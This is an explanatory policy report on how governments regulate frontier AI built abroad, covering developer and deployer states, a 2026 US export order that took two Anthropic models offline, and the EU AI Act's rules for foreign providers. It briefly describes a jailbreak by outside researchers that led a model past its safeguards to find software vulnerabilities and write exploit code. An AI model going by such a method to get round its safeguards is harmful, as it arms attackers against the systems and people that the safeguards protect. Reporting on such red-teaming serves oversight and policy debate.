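# Regulating frontier AI built in another country

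## Where frontier AI is built and what that gives a regulator

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that AI has users in nearly 150 countries but that the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. Most governments that want to regulate frontier AI would therefore be regulating something that a foreign company makes abroad, mostly with staff who live there.

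A law that covers such a model is fairly easy to write but harder to enforce, because the regulator may have no way to inspect the model, question the engineers who built it, or stop them from training the next one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, covers foreign models, since a developer from outside the EU that places a model on the European market must appoint a representative there. But enforcement also requires that the developer be subject to European jurisdiction. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that the Act cannot guarantee this. Its example is Claude Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic held back from public release because of its cybersecurity risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access.

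### Developer states and deployer states

*Global AI Governance*, an analysis by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer for the Oxford law faculty's blog, divides the world into developer states, where companies build the underlying models, and deployer states, where businesses adapt existing models to particular uses. For frontier AI, the terms can be a little narrower. A developer state is one where a frontier developer has its seat and does its main work. A deployer state is one whose people and firms use frontier models built elsewhere.

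The line between developer and deployer states is blurred. The United States and China are also deployer states, because their own firms use the models in large numbers. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a special purpose, moves some development work into deployer states. Hacker and colleagues also name France, alongside the United States and China, as a home of the most advanced developers, followed by "very few other states". The distinction still reflects how difficult the regulator's job is. Hacker and colleagues think that deployer states can enforce rules against local firms that use AI, but they call enforcement against the few large developers abroad a significantly bigger challenge.

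### Three footholds

A government can regulate AI only if its jurisdiction covers a person it can summon, a building it can enter or a sale it can forbid.

Jurisdiction over the company and its staff gives a government the most power. The government can demand documents from a company on its territory, search the company's offices, fine it and prosecute its managers. Its orders can also govern what the company does in other countries. In June 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, restricted access to a model both from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States.

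A government has jurisdiction over data centres on its territory, so it can inspect them, refuse them permits, cut their electricity or seize their machines. It may still have little control over what the machines do, because customers rent computing power remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns for this reason that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

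Nearly every state has some power over foreign developers through its jurisdiction over sales. A government can attach conditions to market access, fine a seller who breaks them, or shut the seller out. When a developer has no office or assets in the country, the strength of this power depends on how much the developer wants customers there.

A government does not necessarily control the AI industry in its country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped countries' positions in the AI supply chain, separating those held by a country's companies from those located on its territory. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine recorded positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither connection alone establishes government control. Taiwan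 may be the clearest example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, yet US export controls do much to determine which countries may buy those chips.

The table shows which footholds apply at each stage of a model's life. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside its own company, whether or not the model is later released.

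| Stage | Company and staff | Facilities on the territory | Sales to local users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full reach: the government can ask questions, demand records or order a halt | Only if the training runs on local machines | None at the time; a later sale can carry a duty to disclose how training went |
| Internal deployment | Full reach | Only if the model runs on local machines | None, unless the developer also sells there |
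| Release | Can delay or forbid it, at home and abroad | Can keep the model off local machines | Can delay or forbid it in that territory |
| Use | Through the developer's logs, settings and safeguards | Through machines that serve the model locally | Through conditions on the seller and rules for local users |
| Incident | Can question staff, secure evidence and order a fix | Can secure local machines and logs | Can fine, suspend or ban; evidence held abroad depends on the developer's help or another government's |

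A deployer state with no data centres has only the powers in the last column, and the top rows of that column are nearly empty. It cannot see what happens before the first sale. This gap is widest when a developer keeps its strongest model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because a foreign authority then has no public sale to restrict.

Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. After publication, even the developer's home government cannot recall the copies. CEPS makes this point about Europe, whose rules apply beyond its borders but do not stop files from being downloaded across them. The Act's requirement of a representative has little effect once copies circulate that no representative controls.

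### What proximity adds

A developer state's advantage is partly legal. Its regulator can compel a company to produce documents and its staff to give evidence, and a local court will punish a refusal. A foreign regulator has to ask the company or its government, and either may refuse.

Governments near the developers also have advantages that are harder to find in a statute. They tend to get information earlier because their officials meet the engineers, the companies' suppliers and large customers are often in the same country, and employees with concerns know which office to call. A deployer state commonly learns about a model when the developer announces it.

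A regulator also needs some of the few engineers who have trained a frontier model, so that it knows what to ask for and notices when an answer is incomplete. Hacker and colleagues count competition for talent and gaps in information among the main obstacles to regulating the large developers. They also mention the revolving door between companies and regulators, which is a drawback of being close to the developers. An official who came from a developer and may return to one knows the subject but has a reason to be lenient.

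Funding can partly make up for a regulator's distance from AI developers. The AI Office is the European Commission's body for enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models. When it was new, Hacker and colleagues compared its €46.5 million budget with the €116 million the United Kingdom had earmarked for its AI Safety Institute. Britain hosts far less of the industry than the United States, so the higher figure was largely a choice about how much to spend.

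Proximity also does not help if a government does not want to regulate. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) treats state control as requiring both willingness and ability. Companies are as free under a state that could control AI but has credibly committed not to as they are under one that wants to control it but cannot. CERRE, a Brussels research centre that had support from Amazon and Microsoft for this work, adds that a few large companies are easier to watch than many small ones, but they are closer to the state in power and may capture it. That danger seems greatest in the companies' home country, where they are also large employers and investors. Mid-sized powers have the opposite problem, because the concentrated private power they face is, as CERRE puts it, "largely in foreign hands".

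### Querying a model and inspecting it

"Access" to a model can mean several quite different things, and regulators who announce that they have it do not always say which.

The shallowest kind of access is querying. The tester sends the model requests, through the public service or a private connection, and studies the answers. This can show a good deal about what the model can do, even though the tester never holds a copy. CEPS cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) that a preview version of Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, a kind of result that querying can produce. But the tester sees only the behaviour that the chosen requests bring out, and has to trust that customers will get the same version. A developer can deepen this access by supplying a version without its usual safeguards, which shows what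 a user could do after defeating them.

A regulator can learn more with a copy of the weights on its own machines. It can repeat a test as often as it likes, retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and study the computations that lead to an answer. This requires powerful hardware and skilled staff. The regulator must also protect the weights from thieves and foreign intelligence services, and developers cite the risk of theft when they decline to hand the weights over.

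A regulator can use a developer's training logs, lists of data sources, internal test results and staff messages to learn what the company knew, when it knew it, and how it uses the model in-house. Access to the weights would not reveal, for example, that the company saw a warning sign in March and released the model in April, however much the regulator queried the model. Legal compulsion matters most for records and interviews, because a company has the least reason to volunteer them.

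A regulator in any country can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it more closely than it could examine a closed American one. But downloading the model doesn't give the regulator access to the developer's records or any power over the next version.

### Where the developers, the chips and the data are

Most leading developers are American, with several Chinese companies close behind. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Associated Press also highlighted the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

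Broader counts of AI models look less lopsided. A World Bank analysis, reported in VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới*, attributed 50% of AI models up to May 2026 to the United States, 24% to China, 5.2% to the United Kingdom and 3.1% to Canada, with no other economy above 2.3%. But that count weights all models equally, whether or not they are at the frontier. Poleg charted a database of notable models in August 2026 and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

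The database comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that also publishes the most detailed public estimates of where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. The American share has been growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. The report also puts China's share of chips by number at about 18%, well above its share of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips.

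Epoch AI works from customs records, which are least reliable where buyers have a reason to hide. Epoch separately estimates that the compute smuggled into China through 2025 equaled 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. China's share is therefore much less certain than America's. An older Epoch figure put China at 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, but it covers large installations rather than chip deliveries, so comparing it with the newer share does not show a Chinese decline.

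AI compute is also not always owned in the country where it is located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is close to the American share by location, but it includes chips that these companies keep abroad, over which Washington has some power through the owner. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a regulator following one training run might have to deal with a developer, a cloud company and a data centre in three jurisdictions. National totals can also be a poor guide to frontier AI, since most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers.

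Much less is known about where data is stored. Epoch's trackers cover chips and data centres, and developers disclose little about where they keep their training sets. Training works best with the data stored close to the chips, so the working copies are presumably largely in the same places as the compute. The location of user data depends on the service. Some developers let business customers choose a storage region, while DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time of its January 2025 launch listed China as the storage location.

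The place of storage may matter less to a regulator than it seems. The EU's data protection law applies to companies that offer services to people in the Union, wherever their servers are. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from providers under US jurisdiction even when the data are stored abroad.

### Technology at home or a large market

Two views of what this means for regulation have competed in Europe since before the AI Act passed. One is that a government can regulate a technology well only if its own industry makes it, because otherwise the government lacks the expertise to write sensible rules and the leverage to enforce them. Supporters of this view add that strict rules may keep a domestic industry from emerging. Choiseul's *La place de l’Europe dans la course à l’IA* (2024), from a French think tank, warns that Europe risks regulating from a position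 of weakness and industrial dependence on the United States or China.

The phrase people usually attach to this view comes from a speech Emmanuel Macron gave in Toulouse on 11 December 2023, three days after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. The French government's press release *France 2030* (2023) confirms the visit. English versions of the phrase differ. In Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023), he warned against regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". In Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, he said Europe could choose to regulate faster and more strongly than its competitors, but would then regulate "things that we will no longer produce or invent". The first version treats the loss of industry as a fact that already limits the rules,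 while the second treats it as a result of them. Both outlets reported a complaint about competitiveness. Macron did not claim that Europe would be unable to enforce its law against foreigners, though the phrase can be used to make that argument.

The opposing view is that a government that controls access to a large market can set terms for developers wherever their laboratories are, because developers want customers. When some technology executives threatened to leave over the draft Act, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said, "No companies will do that, as the EU market is the biggest digital market" (Kramer Levin, *France's take on artificial intelligence*). In January 2024, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, answered Macron's criticism by arguing that the Act would strengthen innovation and research and give the market legal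 certainty (ANSA, 2024). Scholars call it the Brussels effect when companies apply European rules everywhere.

The market argument applies only to large markets. Hacker and colleagues, who are otherwise hopeful about deployer states, think that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad, and they advise the others to cooperate and work through international technical standards. The argument for technology at home assumes that the home government is willing to act. If that argument is right, developer states should learn of dangerous models sooner and stop them faster than anyone else can. If the market argument is right, a developer that stands to lose a large market should open its models and records to a foreign regulator that cannot compel it.

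## The United States order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide that night. The episode is a good test of the claim that the government of the country where a developer is based can stop a model faster than anyone else. It also raises the question of whether such a government can judge when to do so.

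### From release to return

Three days before the order, on 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government learned of Amazon's report and acted on it.

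The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

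After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June allowing more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Foreign employees of the approved institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the evening of 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July.

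### How one letter stopped a product

Lutnick used export control, a branch of law that mostly concerns goods, software and technical information leaving the country. Congress gave the Commerce Department its current export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them through regulations. Exporters can usually check a published list to see whether a product needs a licence. Neither Anthropic model was on that list. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have listed some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

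BIS can bypass the list by privately informing a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a draft rule or a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers.

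Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will help the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists the countries as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further groups of states. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a company should expect a refusal. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreigners access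 without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order applied inside the United States because American law treats some domestic transfers as exports. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The reasoning is that people take what they learn with them when they leave. On Lutnick's reading, if a French engineer had opened Fable 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, that would have been an export to France, unless the engineer had a green card, because lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

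Anthropic therefore had to sort its users by nationality. Websites can use internet addresses to block visitors from a given country, but they cannot tell a visitor's nationality from an address. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it cut off all users.

Business customers made foreign users harder to identify. Many connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. National Law Review (2026) pointed out that foreign employees might then use a restricted model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool, and that some systems send requests automatically. A passport check at Anthropic's login page would have missed these employees.

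### What officials and Anthropic said about the jailbreak

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the same day that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The public could not read the order until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and learned of the later letters from reporters who had seen them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. He presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

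Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours, and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had also set the safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It believed Amazon's technique had only got the model to do something within that margin.

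Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. If these results are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated abilities from foreigners, who could get them from a Chinese company.

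Anthropic had much to gain from this result, and the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they don't show what a patient attacker could have extracted with the same technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts from outside the company did support Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

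In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick which technical evaluations supported the order and who had taken part in them. They also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models to the same standard, and what would have to happen before it lifted the order. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Axios reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

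Some observers suspected that the order's real purpose was to punish Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated Lutnick's order when it came out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

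The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal judge in California called the supply-chain designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided federal appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both rulings concerned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so they don't prove Lutnick's motive. His quick withdrawal of the order is at least as consistent with a security concern as with a grudge.

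### Whether using a model is an export

The most doubtful part of the order was its assumption that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user types a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and so suggests that BIS did not already have it.

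Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If users can copy a model's abilities through its answers, giving them access might amount to releasing the technology.

The essay replies by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. It would therefore be odd to treat a conversation with a model as an export just because distillation is possible.

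The order's scope and the way Lutnick issued it also drew objections. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

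The best legal argument for the order is that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. A sufficiently detailed answer about how to build such a tool might therefore qualify, and the user would certainly receive it. If a jailbreak made such answers available, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, officials had a reason to stop all access by foreigners until someone fixed the jailbreak. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents this as the conservative choice, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical dispute later.

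Mayer Brown doubts the government's authority but accepts that the public record supports some concern about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic had contributed to that record by holding back its first Mythos model as too dangerous and by advertising Fable 5's safeguards as what kept the same abilities from the public. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

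This argument justifies a short emergency suspension better than an open-ended one. It also differs somewhat from Lutnick's argument, because he restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone build.

A court might have resolved the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. But *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the order. The government can therefore claim the same authority again.

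Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It had called the order a misunderstanding but complied and negotiated. Fortune (2026) suggested a commercial reason for its cooperation: the company had filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion, and open hostility with the administration could have harmed the share sale. A home government may therefore get a company to comply even when its legal position is weak, because the company needs the government's goodwill for other things.

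### The price of withdrawal

According to DW, Lutnick lifted the order in return for three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* quotes the end of the letter, in which Commerce reserves the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is broad enough to cover almost anything.

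Anthropic said that when a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give designated government testers the model and its safeguards before broad release. It also promised to lend the testers technical staff, tell the government about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. The company had already worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years, so some of these commitments expanded existing practice. Even so, Commerce obtained expanded promises of early access less than three weeks after its first letter, and no statute required them. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary framework for such cooperation.

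The government also obtained a technical change. To block Amazon's technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags Fable 5 users' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Stopping a model and judging it

Lutnick's order took the models offline in an evening, but the government needed more than two weeks to decide that Fable 5 was safe enough to return. Most of what the government knew about the model came from tests that did not require export controls. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon gave the warning that led to the order.

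According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the technical case for shutting the model down looks weak. But this is Anthropic's account, and strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries an intelligence agency.

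It was also unclear who had the authority to decide. On 18 June, the House members asked Lutnick who in the administration would make the decision. On 27 June, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve Fable 5's return, although other government agencies had decided it could return safely.

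The agencies also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. Such scores would bind Anthropic itself, but regulators will need a scale like this if they want to treat developers alike.

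Hosting Anthropic therefore gave the United States more power to stop the model than insight into the danger. Britain's institute had tested the same safeguards before the launch, but the British government could not have ordered the worldwide shutdown or exempted British users from it.

### The hub and its owner

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes this kind of power in general terms. International networks that carry money or information tend to grow unevenly, so that much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

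One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. They argue that a state needs both effective jurisdiction over a hub and suitable domestic institutions to use it in these ways.

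The United States met both conditions in June 2026. Users around the world depended on a model that a San Francisco company controlled, and American law let a single cabinet member issue an order with immediate effect. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a serious obstacle to controlling open-weight models, but Fable 5's users never had a copy, so Anthropic could withdraw the model from all of them at once.

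Lutnick's first letter used the chokepoint crudely. Farrell and Newman describe states that deny adversaries access to a network, but in this case American customers lost access too. The letter of 26 June fits the theory more closely, because it restored access for approved US institutions but not for foreign ones. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to a partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved users let Washington exclude such partners.

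There is less evidence of the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It has promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. Officials will therefore learn something about how people abroad use the model, but the published commitments do not include access to the conversations, so officials will get much less than the Treasury got from SWIFT.

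The chokepoint was also narrower than a payment network's, because customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although these were less capable. Both are American, so Washington could try to restrict them in the same way. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kimi K2.7, by contrast, comes from a Chinese developer. Farrell and Newman warn in a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other powers can now use chokepoints of their own. Each time Washington uses an American hub as a chokepoint, it also gives foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier it does not control.

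### Europe during the shutdown

No European regulator had the legal power to bring the models back, because controlling access to a market does not let a regulator make a company sell a product that its home government has restricted. The European Commission, which was also seeking access to Mythos for its own experts, warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Losing the models may have harmed allies' security, since Axios wrote that the loss had stunted their cyber capabilities.

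French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that the American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences, according to *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) by IO+, a Dutch technology news site. IO+ also reported that the shutdown severely disrupted European laboratories that had built the models into their research and put them at a disadvantage to American ones.

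Both claims seem exaggerated. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline, so few laboratories could have come to depend on it, and IO+ does not name any that did. American researchers lost the model at the same time. They had an advantage only from 26 June, and only if they worked for an institution on Lutnick's list. Baptiste's concern makes more sense as a warning about a longer shutdown, or about losing a model that laboratories had used for a year.

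European companies learned that a contract with an American developer offers little protection against an order from the developer's government. Even an American customer, Legion, was affected, because its developers in Canada lost the model when Anthropic shut it down. National Law Review advised companies to find out which of their tools depend on a restricted model and prepare to route the work elsewhere. According to IO+, the episode strengthened calls for Europe to build its own computing systems. That would take years, and European developers would still have to produce a model good enough to replace the American ones.

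Fable 5 came back to European users in July on the same terms as for everyone else. Lutnick had lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 too, but Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored that model for a set of US organisations. The company was still coordinating with the American government over when its international partners could have access.

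## The EU AI Act and models built outside Europe

The US government used its authority over the company that made Fable 5 to take the model offline. The European Union has no such authority over most frontier developers, so it regulates them as sellers. One chapter of its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers have had to follow this chapter since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

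### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. She gives five conditions for it. A jurisdiction needs a market so large that companies would rather obey than leave. It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules. It has to choose strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets looser ones. The rules have to aim at inelastic targets, which cannot move elsewhere to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital. The last condition is non-divisibility, because a company extends a European standard to the rest of the world only if making one version of its product costs less than making two.

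The Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside Europe although no law there requires it, and de jure when other states write similar rules into their own law. The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, had both effects.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's framework to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They tentatively expected parts of the law to have both de facto and de jure effects. They thought a de facto effect was most likely among large American companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy some of its rules, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States. They considered a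 "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than Europe. Lutnick's export order did change a product worldwide in 2026, but he did not need a strict AI law to issue it.

Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction is still untested. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also discussed "foundation models", an older name for general-purpose models. The proposal had no specific rules for these models, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add some, which later happened. They also noted that developers might want their models to meet EU requirements by default so that customers' products would too.

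Only some of a frontier developer's work is non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical to do differently in each market. A training run is too expensive to repeat for one region, and security against theft of a model's weights covers every customer. Labels, data storage and launch dates are much easier to vary by territory. European rules on how a company tests and secures a model are therefore likely to have more effect outside Europe than rules on what users see.

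Evidence of a de jure effect is harder to interpret. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. But Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so it is hard to tell how much they took from the EU.

### From a training run to a fine

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web, says the EU regulator can reach a lab even if it is based in the US.

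Under Article 54, a foreign provider's authorised representative in the EU checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the AI Office on request. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact and copies of the documents inside the EU, but this arrangement doesn't give it access to the provider's engineers. Only the provider pays fines under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

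The Act has two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission applies these rules to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold.

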